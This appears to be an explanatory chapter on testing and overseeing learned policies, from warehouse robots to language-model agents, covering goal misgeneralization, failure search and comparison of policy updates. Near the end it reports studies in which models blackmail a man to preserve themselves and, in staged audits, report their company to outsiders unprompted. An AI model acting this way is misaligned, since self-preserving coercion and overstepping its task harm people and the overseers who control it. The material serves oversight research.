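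Langosco and colleagues call this goal misgeneralization. In a new situation, the agent keeps its skills but pursues a goal other than the one its designers rewarded. The Amidar agent failed differently, because its memorized moves stopped working when the game changed. They argue that a wrong goal may be more dangerous than lost skills, since a capable agent can use its skills to do harm. The reward function for CoinRun was correct, so nobody could have found the fault by reading it.

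The same kind of failure occurred in other games. An agent that had learned to reach a yellow line chose a yellow gem over a red line 89% of the time. Another agent was rewarded only for opening chests, but had trained where keys were scarce. When given twice as many keys as chests, it went out of its way to collect all the keys before opening the last chest.

A successful test can mislead too, because an agent that ignores the coin will sometimes run into it. In *CoinRun* (2023), an agent trained with the coin always at the end of the level still got the coin in 59% of test levels, against 55.5% for a baseline agent. At that rate, it would get the coin in five levels in a row about 7% of the time. A better test puts the coin where the agent has to leave its usual route to reach it.

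### Situations that separate two goals

The goals "reach the coin" and "reach the end" require the same actions whenever the coin is at the end. *Mitigating Goal Misgeneralization via Minimax Regret* (Abdel Sadek, Farrugia-Roberts and colleagues, 2025) defines a situation as failing to distinguish a wrong goal from the intended one if every policy that is best for the wrong goal is also best for the intended one. If a policy pursues the wrong goal perfectly, an overseer who watches it only in such situations will never see it make a mistake, however many they watch.

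Including a few distinguishing situations in training may not be enough. Suppose returns run from 0 to 1 and training stops once the policy's average return is within ε of the best possible. Abdel Sadek and colleagues prove that a policy pursuing the wrong goal can meet this standard if distinguishing situations make up no more than a share ε of training. For example, if workers crossed away from a line in 0.5% of the robot's training runs, failing completely in those runs would lower the robot's average return by at most 0.005.

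The share of training levels that must put the goal somewhere unusual varies. In one of their mazes, the cheese was usually in the corner, and standard training taught a mouse to head there unless about 10% of training levels put the cheese elsewhere. In a second maze, 1% was enough. Langosco and colleagues found that placing coins randomly in 2% of CoinRun levels greatly reduced the problem. In *Goal Misgeneralization* (2022), spreading the training coins over the last fifth of the level was enough. An overseer who hears that training included "some" workers away from the lines therefore still needs to test the robot in that situation.

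### Letting another policy drive first

Frost, Watkins and colleagues (2021), in *Explaining Reinforcement Learning Policies through Counterfactual Trajectories*, propose a way to show people more than the usual training behavior:

1. Run the agent's policy in the training environment and pause at a random moment.
2. Let a second policy, which explores, control the agent for a fixed number of steps.
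3. Hand control back to the agent's own policy and let it finish.
4. Show people videos that start from the moment of the handover.

COViz, by contrast, forces a single alternative action to show what it would have led to. Here, the detour is only a way to get the agent to a new state. Placing the agent in a random state would be quicker, but many random states are impossible, such as one with a robot inside a shelf. A state reached by legal moves is at least possible in the training environment.

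The method assumes that the exploring policy covers the situations the agent will meet in use. If p(s) is the probability that a run starts in state s, the aim is

p_explore(s) ≈ p_use(s)

If the environment also responds to actions as it did in training, the videos will show roughly what the agent will do in use. Nobody knows p_use in advance, so Frost and colleagues suggest visiting all reachable states equally often, unless the overseer knows which ones are likely. They expect the method to work for some distribution shifts and not for others:

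| Change between training and use | Warehouse example | Should the videos help? |
|---|---|---|
| Unusual start, reachable in training | the shift starts in a loading bay the robot seldom visits | yes |
| Start unreachable in training | a storeroom that was always locked | probably not |
| New layout that the agent hardly registers | a missing section of shelving | yes |
| Different physics everywhere | new tires double the braking distance | probably not |
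| Different physics in a few places | an oil patch knocks the robot off its route | yes for what it does next, no for the skid |

The CoinRun fault belongs in the second row. The exploring policy can move only the agent, and the coin stays at the end of every training level whatever the agent does. Likewise, if simulated workers cross only at painted lines, a robot could explore every aisle without meeting a worker who crosses elsewhere. To expose either fault, someone has to change the simulator as well.

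### What people learned from the videos

Frost and colleagues tested the first kind of shift on online workers in the United States. The agent moved around a small grid with four connected rooms and had to reach a goal. Each participant watched ten videos and answered ten questions. The researchers chose the videos in one of three ways:

- **Random:** ten ordinary runs from the training room.
- **Critical:** runs from the training room that contained the agent's most critical states, measured by entropy.
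- **Counterfactual:** ten runs that began wherever the exploring policy had taken the agent.

In the first task, participants saw the agent in a room where it usually failed and chose which of three videos showed what it did next. In the second, they predicted whether the agent would reach its goal. This task used two agents, one that succeeded only from the top-left room and another only from the bottom-right room. All the ordinary runs began in the top-left room, and the questions covered all four rooms.

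| Videos | What happens next (people) | Success or failure (people) |
|---|---|---|
| Random | 4.0% correct (10) | 63.2% correct (19) |
| Critical | 14.6% correct (10) | 64.1% correct (17) |
| Counterfactual | 36.4% correct (10) | 69.0% correct (21) |
| Blind guessing | 33.3% correct | 50% correct |

Counterfactual videos did significantly better than the other two kinds in the first task, but the three groups did not differ significantly in the second. Even in the first task, people with counterfactual videos did not do detectably better than guessing, with only about 100 answers to compare. The other two groups did far worse than guessing, probably because they had mostly watched the agent succeed and chose a wrong answer that showed it succeeding again. The study is therefore better evidence that training videos mislead people than that counterfactual videos inform them.

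The scores in the second task are also less impressive than they look, because each agent succeeded from only one room in four. If the questions covered the rooms evenly, someone who always answered "failure" would have been right 75% of the time. Frost and colleagues noticed that many participants assumed an agent that does well in one situation does well everywhere.

The study was easier than real oversight because it used a small grid with a known map, where the researchers could write the exploring policy by hand. The policy picked a reachable square at random and walked there. In a warehouse, someone would have to train an exploring policy, and it might never find the rare situations that matter. The study tested whether varied videos help people, but not whether exploration can supply them.

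The researchers also designed the wrong answers by hand to look clearly different from the agent's real behavior, but an overseer may have to tell apart two policies that differ only at a crossing. The wrong answers could also have exaggerated the method's advantage, because people who had seen only successes were likely to choose a wrong answer that showed the agent succeeding.

### Searching for extreme values

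Exploration spreads its effort over every reachable state. Rupprecht, Ibrahim and Pal (2019), in *Finding and Visualizing Weaknesses of Deep Reinforcement Learning Agents*, instead generate images of situations in which the agent's own estimates are extreme. They first train a network on 10,000 frames of play to turn a short code x into a realistic frame. They then adjust the code to minimize

E(x) = T(x) + αR(x)

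To find situations that look hopeless to the agent, for example, the target T is roughly the agent's highest Q-value for the generated frame. The penalty R grows as the code becomes less like the codes of real frames, and α sets its weight. Other targets find frames in which one action is very good and another very bad, or in which the agent strongly favors a particular action.

In Seaquest, the team searched for frames that gave each action a high value. For every action, many of these frames showed the oxygen nearly gone, when the only sensible action is to go up. The team suspected that the agent had not learned to surface for air, and when they watched it play, suffocation was its main cause of death.

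They also trained a simulated car among pedestrians who crossed carefully, then generated 16 situations that the car rated as bad. These contained other cars and traffic lights, but none showed the car about to hit a person. When they then tested the car among pedestrians looking at their phones, it ran people over.

In that case, the clue was something missing from the images, and the researchers noticed it themselves. They did not test whether anyone else would notice it, and the people who judged Pong agents hardly reacted to a missing critical state. For the faulty warehouse robot, this search would probably leave out workers, as HIGHLIGHTS did.

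An agent's value estimates can also suggest a goal it doesn't pursue. The CoinRun agent's estimates, which came from a separate network, were highest near the end wall, whether or not a coin was visible. When Langosco and colleagues made the wall passable, the agent reached it 114 times and ran straight through every time. Someone who relied on the estimates would have expected the agent to stop at the wall.

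### Searching for actual failures

Newer methods mostly look for failures that people have defined, such as a collision, so a fault in the agent's own estimates can't hide them. Many come from fuzz testing, a technique from software engineering that runs a program on large numbers of generated inputs. For an agent, each input is a starting situation. Kang, You and colleagues (2026), in *Evaluating Fuzz Testing for Reinforcement Learning Agents*, gave five such methods and plain random testing 12 hours each on three tasks. The hardest was driving in CARLA, a realistic traffic simulator, where a failure meant a collision or not arriving in time:

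| Method | How it chooses tests | Failures found | Kinds of failure |
|---|---|---|---|
| MDPFuzz | makes quick changes to earlier tests | 291 | 2.0 |
| QDFuzz | looks for failures with different behavior | 195 | 4.2 |
| G-Model | generates unusual tests with a diffusion model | 188 | 10.4 |
| Random | picks at random | 157 | 6.2 |
| CureFuzz | favors novel situations | 140 | 7.4 |
| SeqDivFuzz | cuts short runs that resemble earlier ones | 77 | 8.4 |

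The figures are averages over five runs, and for several methods they varied widely between runs. An overseer would probably learn more from G-Model's ten kinds of failure than from MDPFuzz's hundred extra failures of only two kinds. Random testing came second on both of the simpler tasks, so a company should try it before a more sophisticated method. The methods found failures from almost entirely different starting situations, which is a good reason to combine them.

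A search can turn up situations that no agent could handle, such as a worker dropping from a shelf in front of a warehouse robot. To exclude these, Kang and colleagues counted a failure only if a second, independently trained policy succeeded from the same start. This check can also discard real faults. If both policies were trained with a reward that didn't penalize collisions, both would drive at workers, and the check would discard all of those cases.

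Abdel Sadek and colleagues deal with impossible situations by searching for high regret, which is the gap between the best return any policy could get in a situation and the return this policy gets. Regret is zero where no policy could do better. They used the search to choose training levels, and it usually found the rare levels that separated the two goals and made them more common in training. However, the search needs a good estimate of the best possible return. In the game with keys and chests, their most flexible search did worse than ordinary training when it had to use the best score seen so far as its estimate.

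Overseers who already suspect a problem can search recordings of the agent themselves. *ASQ-IT* (Amitai, Amir and Avni, 2025) lets users describe how a clip should start, how it should end and what should happen in between. In a debugging task, people with some knowledge of AI did better with it than with a fixed policy summary. They also formed and tested their own theories about the agent. But the system only retrieves existing clips, so a supervisor who searched for a worker away from a painted line might find none.

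### Generated scenes for real robots

*Evaluating Gemini Robotics Policies in a Veo World Simulator* (2025), from Google DeepMind's robotics team, tests policies for camera-guided robots on edited photographs of real scenes. An image editor adds an object or changes the background, and a video model predicts what the cameras will see as the robot acts. The team compared the predictions with more than 1,600 real trials. The simulator correctly ranked the kinds of change by how much they hurt a policy's performance, but it underestimated the success rates.

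The videos also showed how the robot failed. When told to put an unfamiliar pink brush in a bowl, it reached for a familiar banana, a mistake similar to the CoinRun agent's. When told "Quick, grab the red block!", it touched a person's hand on the way. The team reproduced this and other unsafe actions with real props. However, each simulation lasted only eight seconds, objects sometimes appeared from nowhere, and people had to score the results.

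*Predictive Red Teaming* (Majumdar, Sharma and colleagues, 2025) measures how unfamiliar an edited photograph is to the policy's own network, instead of using simulation. Across twelve changes, its predicted success rates were wrong by an average of 10 percentage points for one policy and 19 for another. The real trials gave results that intuition would not predict. Changing the height of the table by a few centimeters cut one robot's success rate from about 65% to about 10%, while a person standing close to the table made almost no difference. *Geometric Red-Teaming for Robotic Manipulation* (2025) searches for small changes in an object's shape that make a robot drop or miss it.

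Learned simulators have since become very good at predicting average performance. In *Beyond Successful Robot Demonstrations* (2026), predicted success rates for six policies had a correlation of 0.983 with the real ones. The simulator received the first image of each session and the policy's actions, and a language model judged the resulting videos. But a simulator can get the average right and still miss a rare fault. *RoboWorld* (2026) extends simulated testing to places such as nuclear facilities and mine tunnels, where large-scale trials are infeasible and few real trials will be available to check the predictions.

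### Ten starting situations for the warehouse robot

Suppose the supervisor has time for ten tests. In training, workers always walked upright, wore orange vests and crossed at painted lines. Any of three rules would explain why the robot waited for them: it stops for people, for vests or for lines. The first tests should use situations where these rules predict different behavior.

In *Failure-Based Testing for Deep Reinforcement Learning Agents*, Lin, Meng and Zheng (2026) point out that testers can usually tell from the task what makes a situation difficult, such as more traffic or a faster start. Their method tests the hardest situations first, then spreads the remaining tests evenly across the others, because agents sometimes pass a hard test and fail an easier one. It needed less than half as many tests as random testing to find a failure.

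The supervisor should also hold a few tests back. Parashar, Garg and colleagues (2024), in *Failure Prediction from Limited Hardware Demonstrations*, use simulations to choose the first few real trials, then choose the others in light of the results. For the warehouse robot, the plan might be:

| Test | Starting situation | Reason | Robot should |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | worker in a vest at a line, 2 meters away | same as training | wait |
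| 2 | the same worker, no line | people or vests, not lines | wait |
| 3 | worker without a vest, no line | people, not vests | wait |
| 4 | line and a hanging vest, nobody there | needless stops | go |
| 5 | worker in a vest crouching at a line | new posture | wait |
| 6 | worker running towards the crossing from 6 meters away | hard case | wait |
| 7 | as in test 1, but in a loading bay the robot seldom visits | unusual start | wait |
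| 8–10 | chosen after the first seven | follow up failures or fill gaps | depends |

The faulty copy would fail test 1. A robot that stops only for lines would pass test 1 but fail tests 2 and 3, and one that stops only for vests would fail test 3. Even the sound robot might fail test 6, since it drives on when a worker is 6 meters away. For test 7, someone can steer the robot into the loading bay and then hand back control, as in the method of Frost and colleagues.

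If the robot fails test 3, the supervisor could use the remaining tests to find out how much of a vest it needs to see. If it passes everything, one test could be run at 4 meters, in the widest gap between the distances tried so far. Another could cover an ordinary change similar to the one in table height, such as a camera that sits slightly lower after a repair.

The supervisor should record whether the robot waits rather than whether it hits anything, because the faulty copy would drive past ten workers without a collision about 31% of the time. The supervisor also shouldn't estimate a failure rate from ten passes. Even if the ten situations were a random sample of the robot's future work, a robot that passed all ten could still have a failure rate of up to 26%, at 95% confidence.

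## Comparing two policies and judging an update

After a robot passes its tests and starts work, its maker will eventually send a new version of the policy, and the supervisor must decide whether to install it. Repeating the same ten tests helps only if at least one covers a situation where the two versions act differently, and there may be very few such situations. *What an RL agent relearns, retains and overlooks* (2026) describes an agent that continued training after its card game was updated. Its play changed around two altered cards and almost nowhere else, and it still played the old version as well as an agent that had stayed on that version. Someone who compared a few random recordings from before and after the update would probably have missed the change.

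### Why separate summaries can look alike

*I Don't Think So* (Amitai and Amir, 2021) identifies two problems with comparing two versions of a policy by making a HIGHLIGHTS summary of each. Good agents tend to agree on which situations matter most and on what to do there, so their summaries can look the same even if the policies differ in many other places. If the summaries show different situations, the viewer can't tell what one agent would have done in the other's place.

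The warehouse robots run into both problems. Amitai and Amir use a variant of HIGHLIGHTS that measures importance as the gap between the best action and the second-best:

| Situation | Sound robot | Faulty copy |
|---|---|---|
| Open aisle | 0.5 | 0.5 |
| Crossing, worker nearby | 1.5 | 0.8 |
| Charging dock | 2.0 | 2.0 |

If each summary has room for one clip, both show the same docking. Under the original measure, only the sound robot's clip would show the crossing, so the supervisor would see a difference but still not learn how the copy behaves near workers.

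### Following both policies from the same moment

Amitai and Amir's solution is to make one summary of both agents, built from the moments where they would act differently. These are the steps in Amitai and Amir's published version (2022), with the settings for the game Frogger:

1. Let one policy, the leader, play in a simulator. At every step, check which action the other policy would take.
2. When the actions differ, save the state and let the other policy carry on alone for five steps. Then go back to the saved state and continue with the leader.
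3. After ten games, swap the roles and repeat, because the leader determines which situations come up.
4. Rank the disagreements by how far apart the two paths end.
5. Show the top five as short clips with both agents on the screen, leaving out clips that largely overlap.

For the ranking, they rescale each agent's Q-values so that its lowest is 0 and its highest is 1. The value of a state, V(s), is the sum of the two agents' best rescaled Q-values there. If the leader's path ends in state x and the other's in state y, the importance of the disagreement is

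|V(x) − V(y)|

Disagreements between two agents can be ranked by how far apart the agents end up, or by how strongly each agent rejects the other's action. Two cars may disagree completely about whether to overtake on the left or the right, then end up in the same place a few seconds later. The first method ranks this disagreement low, although the second would rank it high.

The sound robot and its copy act identically in the aisle and at the dock, so they disagree only at crossings with a worker nearby. All five clips will show one robot waiting while the other drives past a person. The supervisor can see which robot is wrong without knowing any Q-values or waiting for a collision.

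The ranking is less reliable. Suppose that after five steps the sound robot is still waiting and the copy has reached the open aisle beyond. The sound robot's position is worth 0.75 by its own estimates and 0.96 by the copy's, or 1.71 in total. The copy's position is worth 1.00 by both sets of estimates, or 2.00 in total. The importance, which is the difference between these totals, is only 0.29 out of a possible 2, and the copy seems to have ended up in the better place. A collision might not change this, because the value of the last state covers only future rewards. If the copy hit the worker and drove on, the 50 points it lost would not count.

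The low score doesn't matter here because the two policies disagree only at the crossings. But two separately trained networks usually differ in many places, and harmless detours could then push the crossings out of the top five.

The method also depends on what the simulator contains. If no worker comes near a crossing in the simulator, the robots will never disagree there. The method also can't reveal a fault that both versions share. If neither the old policy nor the new one stops for people without orange vests, the policies agree, and the summary leaves those people out.

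### Disagreement clips against separate summaries

Amitai and Amir tested the method on 74 people with three Frogger agents. The expert averaged 110,000 points, an agent with poor vision 55,000, and one with half the expert's training 50,000. Participants saw either disagreement clips or two separate HIGHLIGHTS summaries, and chose the better agent in each pair.

People who saw disagreement clips did significantly better for all three pairs than people who saw separate summaries. The effect sizes in the 2021 version correspond to a gap in success rates of about 49 percentage points for each pair that included the expert, and 24 points for the two weaker agents. People who saw separate summaries often misjudged the expert. Amitai and Amir trace this to a single clip in which it hopped back and forth between logs, which one participant described as "very indecisive". Viewers couldn't see what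 the other agent would have done on those logs, so they had little to compare the hopping with.

The study's design somewhat favored the new method. Both groups watched two videos with the same number of clips, but each disagreement clip showed both agents, so people who watched those clips saw each agent twice as often. Amitai and Amir also slowed those videos down to make the two agents easier to follow. A control group that saw both agents side by side at randomly chosen moments would have shown how much the choice of moments contributed.

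A second study, with 45 people, used cars on a simulated highway. Each car had a different reward, and participants judged which of two cars showed more of a certain trait, such as keeping its distance. Participants did significantly better with disagreement clips for one pair, mostly because the HIGHLIGHTS summary of one car showed it only in the bottom lane. They did somewhat worse with disagreement clips on one question about the other pair, though not significantly. One car in those clips had an empty lane ahead and drove fast, which made it look careless about distance. So the evidence that disagreements help people pick the better agent is much stronger than the evidence that they reveal what each agent is pursuing. The two methods did not differ significantly in people's confidence or satisfaction in either study.

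### Differences in skill and in priorities

The number of times two policies disagree is a poor measure of how much they differ. *Contrastive Explanations for Comparing Preferences of Reinforcement Learning Agents* (Gajcin, Nair and colleagues, 2021) reports on pairs of simulated cars trained with the same reward for the same length of time. Over 1,000 episodes, the cars in each pair still disagreed between 1,843 and 2,910 times.

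They wanted to separate disagreements that come from different priorities from those that come from different skill. A disagreement counts as one of priorities if it meets three conditions:

- both agents are confident in their own choice;
- both value the present situation about equally;
- ten steps later, each is about equally satisfied with where its own choice has led.

The filter worked as intended in the driving task. It found no differences in priorities between cars trained alike, or between a competent car and a poorly trained one. In the comparison between a cautious car and the one with the strongest reward for progress, 927 of 2,756 disagreements passed the filter.

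However, the filter could be dangerous for someone looking for faults. At the crossing, the faulty copy has low confidence because it rates its options almost equally. The two robots' average confidence is 0.68, below the threshold of 0.8. Their values for the situation, 0.75 and 0.96, also differ by more than the allowed 0.1. The filter would therefore discard the only disagreement that matters. A developer can use it to describe two driving styles, but a supervisor should check the disagreements it removes.

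### Four ways to show an update

People who have corrected an agent expect their corrections to have helped, which can lead them to misjudge the next version. *Assessing Policy Updates* (Solomon, Amir and Ben-Porat, 2025) tested whether the right demonstration could counter this. The agent moved around a small board, earning 4 points for a blue ball and 2 for a green one, and losing 2 for a red ball, 3 for stepping in lava and 0.1 for each step. Participants knew these values.

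Of 308 people recruited, 280 remained after exclusions. Each went through five rounds:

1. Watch the agent play on a board.
2. Go back over its moves and correct any that seemed wrong.
3. Receive an update. The software did not retrain the agent, but picked the policy that agreed with the most corrections from a set of six trained in advance with different priorities.
4. See the old and new policies side by side.
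5. Accept or reject the update.

The software chose the board for step 4 in one of three ways. One group (62 people) saw the board on which they had just given feedback. A second group (76) saw a board chosen at random from a set of 18, and a third (73) saw the board on which the two policies' scores differed most. A control group of 69 saw only a notice that the agent had changed and got every update automatically.

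All participants who had a choice knew that an update could make the agent worse. Solomon and colleagues counted a decision as correct overall if the person chose the policy with the higher average score across the 18 boards, and correct locally if they chose the better policy for the feedback board.

| | Feedback board | Most contrasting board |
|---|---|---|
| Updates that made the agent worse: correct overall | 42.0% | 72.7% |
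| Updates that made it better: correct locally | 89.8% | 77.7% |
| Average satisfaction rating | 4.98 | 4.90 |
| "Helped me see how my feedback changed the agent's behavior" | 5.06 | 4.55 |

The first row shows the main result. People who saw the feedback board accepted most of the harmful updates, while people who saw the contrasting board rejected nearly three quarters of them. The contrasting-board group was also slightly more accurate overall when the update was an improvement, so the board seems to have helped them tell harmful updates from improvements (their sensitivity, in signal detection terms) and not just made them more suspicious.

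The reported test statistic fits 29 correct decisions out of 69 for the feedback board and 56 out of 77 for the contrasting board, so this result is based on 146 decisions, far fewer than the 1,400 that 280 people would produce by making five each. Some people probably made more than one of the 146 decisions, but the analysis treats the decisions as independent, so the true uncertainty is larger than the p-value of 0.0002 suggests. Even so, a gap of 31 percentage points is unlikely to be due to chance.

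The result reverses in the second row, where people who wanted to know whether the agent had improved on the board they had corrected did best when they saw that board. A warehouse supervisor who has complained about one crossing should check that crossing, but a replay of it won't show whether the robot now misses its dock.

Across all updates, the contrasting board led to significantly more correct overall decisions than the feedback board or a random one. It also beat the control group, but that group made no decisions. The control group's "accuracy" is the share of updates that helped, 65% across the 18 boards, so the comparison shows that people with the contrasting board did better than if they had accepted every update.

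### Delegation and satisfaction

After the last round, participants chose whether to play for a bonus themselves or let the agent play. Those who had seen contrasting boards ended up with the best agents, averaging 9.77 points, compared with 9.02 for random boards and 8.11 for the control group. They also let the agent play most often, although only the difference from the random-board group was significant.

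More delegation is not an improvement in itself. On average, participants in every group rated the agent as a weaker player than themselves, and many may have been right. Among people who had seen contrasting boards, those who delegated had significantly better agents than those who didn't, which is a better sign than more delegation. No other group showed this pattern.

Participants' satisfaction did not reflect their accuracy. The three groups with demonstrations gave similar satisfaction ratings. People who saw the feedback board were significantly more likely to say that the display showed how their feedback had changed the agent. They were right, but they still accepted most of the harmful updates.

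### When nobody has the true score

The software used the true scoring rule to find the most contrasting board. With that rule and the 18 boards, it could have calculated each policy's average score and told participants which policy was better. The study therefore shows which example informs people best, but not how to find that example when nobody can write down the full score. Warehouse supervisors are usually in that position, because they care about near misses, blocked exits and startled workers as well as deliveries.

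The board where two policies differ most can also mislead. Suppose an update gains half a point on 17 boards and loses 6 points on an eighteenth. Its average rises by 0.14, but the board with the largest difference shows only the loss. Someone who wants the best average should accept the update, but if the loss is a collision with a worker, the supervisor should reject it whatever the average. People need to decide which standard applies before they watch, and the display should show how typical the board is.

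The two agents' own values are one substitute for the true score, but the crossing shows how badly they can rank a dangerous disagreement. A named failure is safer because it doesn't depend on what either agent has learned. *Adaptive Stress Testing* (2018) describes a way to search for situations in which a new system fails and the old one doesn't. Two simulators run in parallel, one for each version, while a learning program chooses disturbances such as a worker's next step. It earns reward when only the new version fails, and more if the disturbances are likely ones. In effect, it looks for the sequence x₀, x₁, … that maximizes

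p(x₀ | s₀) × p(x₁ | s₁) × …

among those that make only the new version fail. A worker who walks onto a crossing at normal speed would therefore rank above one who sprints out from behind a shelf. For the warehouse, "passing within a meter of a worker" would be a better definition of failure than a collision, since the copy usually gets across safely. The supervisor should also run the search the other way round, to find failures that the update has fixed.

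The method comes from work on aircraft collision avoidance, where judging updates has long been a practical problem. TCAS, the system that large airliners must carry, consists of readable if-then rules. *Aircraft Collision Avoidance Systems* (Katz, Moss and colleagues, 2025) reports that changing a rule can nevertheless affect collision risk and the number of alerts in ways that are hard to predict. Even small changes need extensive analysis before approval. So people still need to compare versions of a policy by running them, even when they can read its rules.

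### Asking people which run was better

Human judgment can also replace the score. *Value Alignment Verification* (2020) describes how to check a robot against a reward that a person has in mind but may never have written down, using a small set of questions about rewards, values, preferences or actions. A supervisor who can't put a number on a near miss can still say whether the robot should have waited. Moments where the two versions act differently are a good source of such questions, because judging an action they share doesn't help the supervisor choose between them.

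*RoboArena* (Atreya, Pertsch and colleagues, 2025) used evaluators' preferences to rank seven policies for a robot arm. Evaluators at seven universities chose their own tasks and ran two policies from closely matched starting positions, without knowing which was which. They recorded how far each policy got, which they preferred and why. The team compared the resulting ranking with a reference ranking based on 4,284 runs, in which every policy attempted every task. The ranking from 612 paired comparisons matched the reference better than a conventional evaluation on a fixed set of tasks did, and about 100 comparisons were enough for a good ranking.

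Hiding which version is new should also make people less likely to assume that an update is an improvement. Asking for a reason seems to help too. *RobotArena ∞* (2025), a similar project that uses simulated scenes, found that people chose more accurately when they had to justify their choices in writing.

But preferences have their own bias. Atreya and colleagues' evaluators often gave two runs the same progress score and still preferred one, for instance because the robot moved faster or more confidently. In a warehouse, evaluators with this bias would prefer the faulty copy whenever it drove past a worker without touching anyone, unless they knew to check how close it came.

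If the supervisor only needs to know which version succeeds more often, counting successes is enough. Snyder, Hancock and colleagues (2025), in *Is Your Imitation Learning Policy Better than Mine?*, developed a test that lets people check the results after every trial and stop once the evidence is strong enough. Stopping this way with an ordinary significance test produces too many false positives. The new test needed about 20 trials of each version to distinguish two versions of a towel-folding policy that succeeded in 56% and 92% of trials. For two policies that put a carrot on a plate in 68% and 76% of trials, it was still inconclusive after 100 trials of each. A version that fails at one crossing in a hundred runs would be far harder to detect this way.

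### An update for the warehouse robot

Suppose the maker sends a real update, and the supervisor runs both versions through a simulated week. They disagree 1,460 times. Software groups the disagreements by situation, and the supervisor watches a few clips from each group:

| Situation | Disagreements | Old version | New version | Supervisor's verdict |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Pallet blocking an aisle | 1,200 | waits | detours | better |
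| Dock, battery half full | 250 | docks | leaves | acceptable |
| Crossing, worker 4 meters away | 10 | waits | goes straight | unacceptable |

Five clips drawn at random from the whole list would have about a 3% chance of including the crossing. Grouping guarantees that it appears, provided the software records how close the nearest worker is. The supervisor can also see from the counts that the dangerous change is rare and the useful one is common.

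The supervisor rejects the update and reports the crossing. When a corrected version arrives, the supervisor should compare it with the old one across the whole simulated week. Replaying that crossing and seeing the robot wait is not enough to justify approval, because the correction may have changed the robot's behavior somewhere else.

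## Predicting what a language-model agent will do

The warehouse might also use a language-model agent to read stock records, write to suppliers and place orders. Such an agent is a language model running in a loop. At each step the model reads its context, which holds its instructions, the files and messages it has opened and everything it has written so far. It then writes reasoning and an action, and a program carries out the action and adds the result to the context. This is a sequential decision policy like the robot's, but its states and actions are text. Most techniques for explaining robots and game players need something it lacks.

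| Technique | What it needs | What a language-model agent offers instead |
|---|---|---|
| HIGHLIGHTS clips | Q-values, to score each moment | continuations that the overseer can resample from any step |
| Reward bars | named reward components | rubrics on which a second model grades the agent's conduct |
| Altered scenes and saliency maps | a simple state or an image | a context that the overseer can edit |
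| Counterfactual trajectories and failure searches | a simulator | a sandbox, or a scenario that another model acts out |
| Disagreement clips | two policies in the same state | two model versions that continue the same transcript |
| Decision trees | a short list of inputs and actions | no close equivalent |

Resampling and rubric grades don't measure quite the same things as the Q-values and reward bars they replace. Resampling counts how the agent's runs turn out, whereas a Q-value is the agent's own estimate. A rubric grade is a second model's assessment of what the agent did and doesn't show what drove a choice, as a reward bar does. Language-model agents can also explain their behavior in their own words, which the robot can't do.

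### Scoring a step by resampling

Suppose the agent has to order packing tape for December. At step 6 it reads last year's usage from the wrong column of a spreadsheet, and the order is far too small. The supervisor can measure how much that step mattered:

1. Restore the context and all files to their state just before step 6, and let the agent finish the task 100 times. It chooses its words partly at random, so the runs differ. In this example, 80 orders are right.
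2. Restore everything to its state just after step 6 and repeat. Now 35 orders are right, because the agent sometimes notices the mistake later.
3. Take the difference. The step's importance is |0.35 − 0.80| = 0.45.

With 100 runs from each point, the margin of error is about 0.12 either way. With ten runs it is about 0.39, so a few reruns will reveal only the most damaging steps. The agent also needs a simulated supplier, since nobody can take back 200 real orders.

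Some of the first 100 runs will repeat the mistake. If 25 of them do, and 35% of those still succeed, the other 75 must succeed 95% of the time. Reading the wrong column instead of the correct one then lowers the success rate by 60 percentage points, not 45. But if the agent reads the wrong column every time, it succeeds in 35% of runs from either point, and the calculated importance is zero. Resampling can therefore miss an agent's most consistent fault, much as HIGHLIGHTS missed the faulty robot's.

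To find such a fault, someone has to supply a different action. *Verified Critical Step Optimization for LLM Agents* (2026) searches failed runs for steps where another action turns failure into success. *Let It Flow* (2025) compares success rates before and after a step to find "crucial forks", such as the choice of the right tool. Both use the results to train agents rather than to inform overseers.

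### Which sentences change the outcome

Resampling also works inside a model's chain of thought, the reasoning it writes before it answers. In *Thought Anchors*, Bogdan, Macar and colleagues (2025) studied 20 solutions to hard mathematics problems, mostly with one mid-sized open model. The solutions averaged 144 sentences. For each sentence, they generated 100 continuations with it and 100 without it, and compared the final answers. Of the continuations without it, they counted only those that replaced the sentence with one of a different meaning, which deals with the problem of repeated mistakes.

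Sentences that set a plan or reconsidered an earlier step changed the answer most. Calculations mattered less, because the plan had often already determined them. An older method, which interrupts the model and forces it to answer immediately, had made calculations look most important. If the same holds for agents, a supervisor with little time should first read the sentences that set plans or reconsider earlier steps.

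In *Thought Branches*, Macar, Bogdan and colleagues (2025) applied the method to a staged scenario in which models sometimes blackmail a man by threatening to expose his affair. The models' reasoning often included statements such as "My survival takes precedence over other ethical considerations", which hardly affected their decisions, although most readers would take them as the motive. The team tested this on four models by resampling until the idea no longer appeared anywhere in the reasoning, which took only about one to four attempts. The effect, measured as a Kullback–Leibler divergence, was about 0.001 to 0.003, compared with 0.43 for the two success rates in the tape example. Sentences that planned the blackmail had a larger effect.

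Macar and colleagues suggest that the survival statements are rationalizations. The experiment shows that the models didn't need to write them to reach the decision, but it can't rule out a motive that the models never put into words.

### Editing the context

Overseers can also delete something from the context and see whether the next action changes. *AGORA* (2026) does this to find out which past steps an agent can safely forget. For each of 21,523 pairs of a past step and a present situation, the researchers asked the agent for its next action eight times, four with the past step and four without it, and counted how often the actions differed. An overseer could use the same test to see whether a supplier's email influenced an order. Since an agent may act differently in two identical runs, the overseer should also count how often its actions differ when the email is left in.

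Adding text is less reliable. Macar and colleagues inserted sentences that expressed doubt or raised ethical concerns into the reasoning of models that were heading towards blackmail. Handwritten sentences had little effect. Sentences with a similar meaning that the model itself produced when resampled at that point had much larger effects, and in some cases eliminated the blackmail. So a supervisor who types "I should check the budget first" into an agent's reasoning and sees no change can't conclude that thoughts about the budget make no difference.

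These experiments measured changes in what models do. They did not test whether seeing the importance scores helps people predict what an agent will do, so the argument for showing the scores to overseers relies on reasoning about how the method works.

### Audits in constructed scenarios

A supervisor who wants to know how the ordering agent would react to a bribe needs to test it in a situation that includes one. Anthropic released Petri, a tool for running such tests, in October 2025. A researcher describes a scenario in ordinary language. One model, the auditor, plays the users and invents the results of the agent's tools, and it can rewind the conversation to try a different message. Another model, the judge, grades the transcript from 0 to 1 on qualities such as deception and sycophancy (telling users what they want to hear).

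The first version came with 111 scenarios, which Anthropic ran on 14 models. In some scenarios, an agent with a routine task came across evidence of wrongdoing at its fictional company. Several models tried to report it to outsiders without being asked. Anthropic then changed one feature at a time. Models reported less when their instructions gave them less freedom to act, when the company's leaders weren't involved and when the wrongdoing was less serious. Removing the freedom to act generally had the largest effect.

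Some models tried to report a company for dumping water into the ocean even though the water was clean. Anthropic suggests that the models were following a familiar story more than trying to prevent harm. This suggests that an agent may react to how a situation looks even when the facts are harmless.

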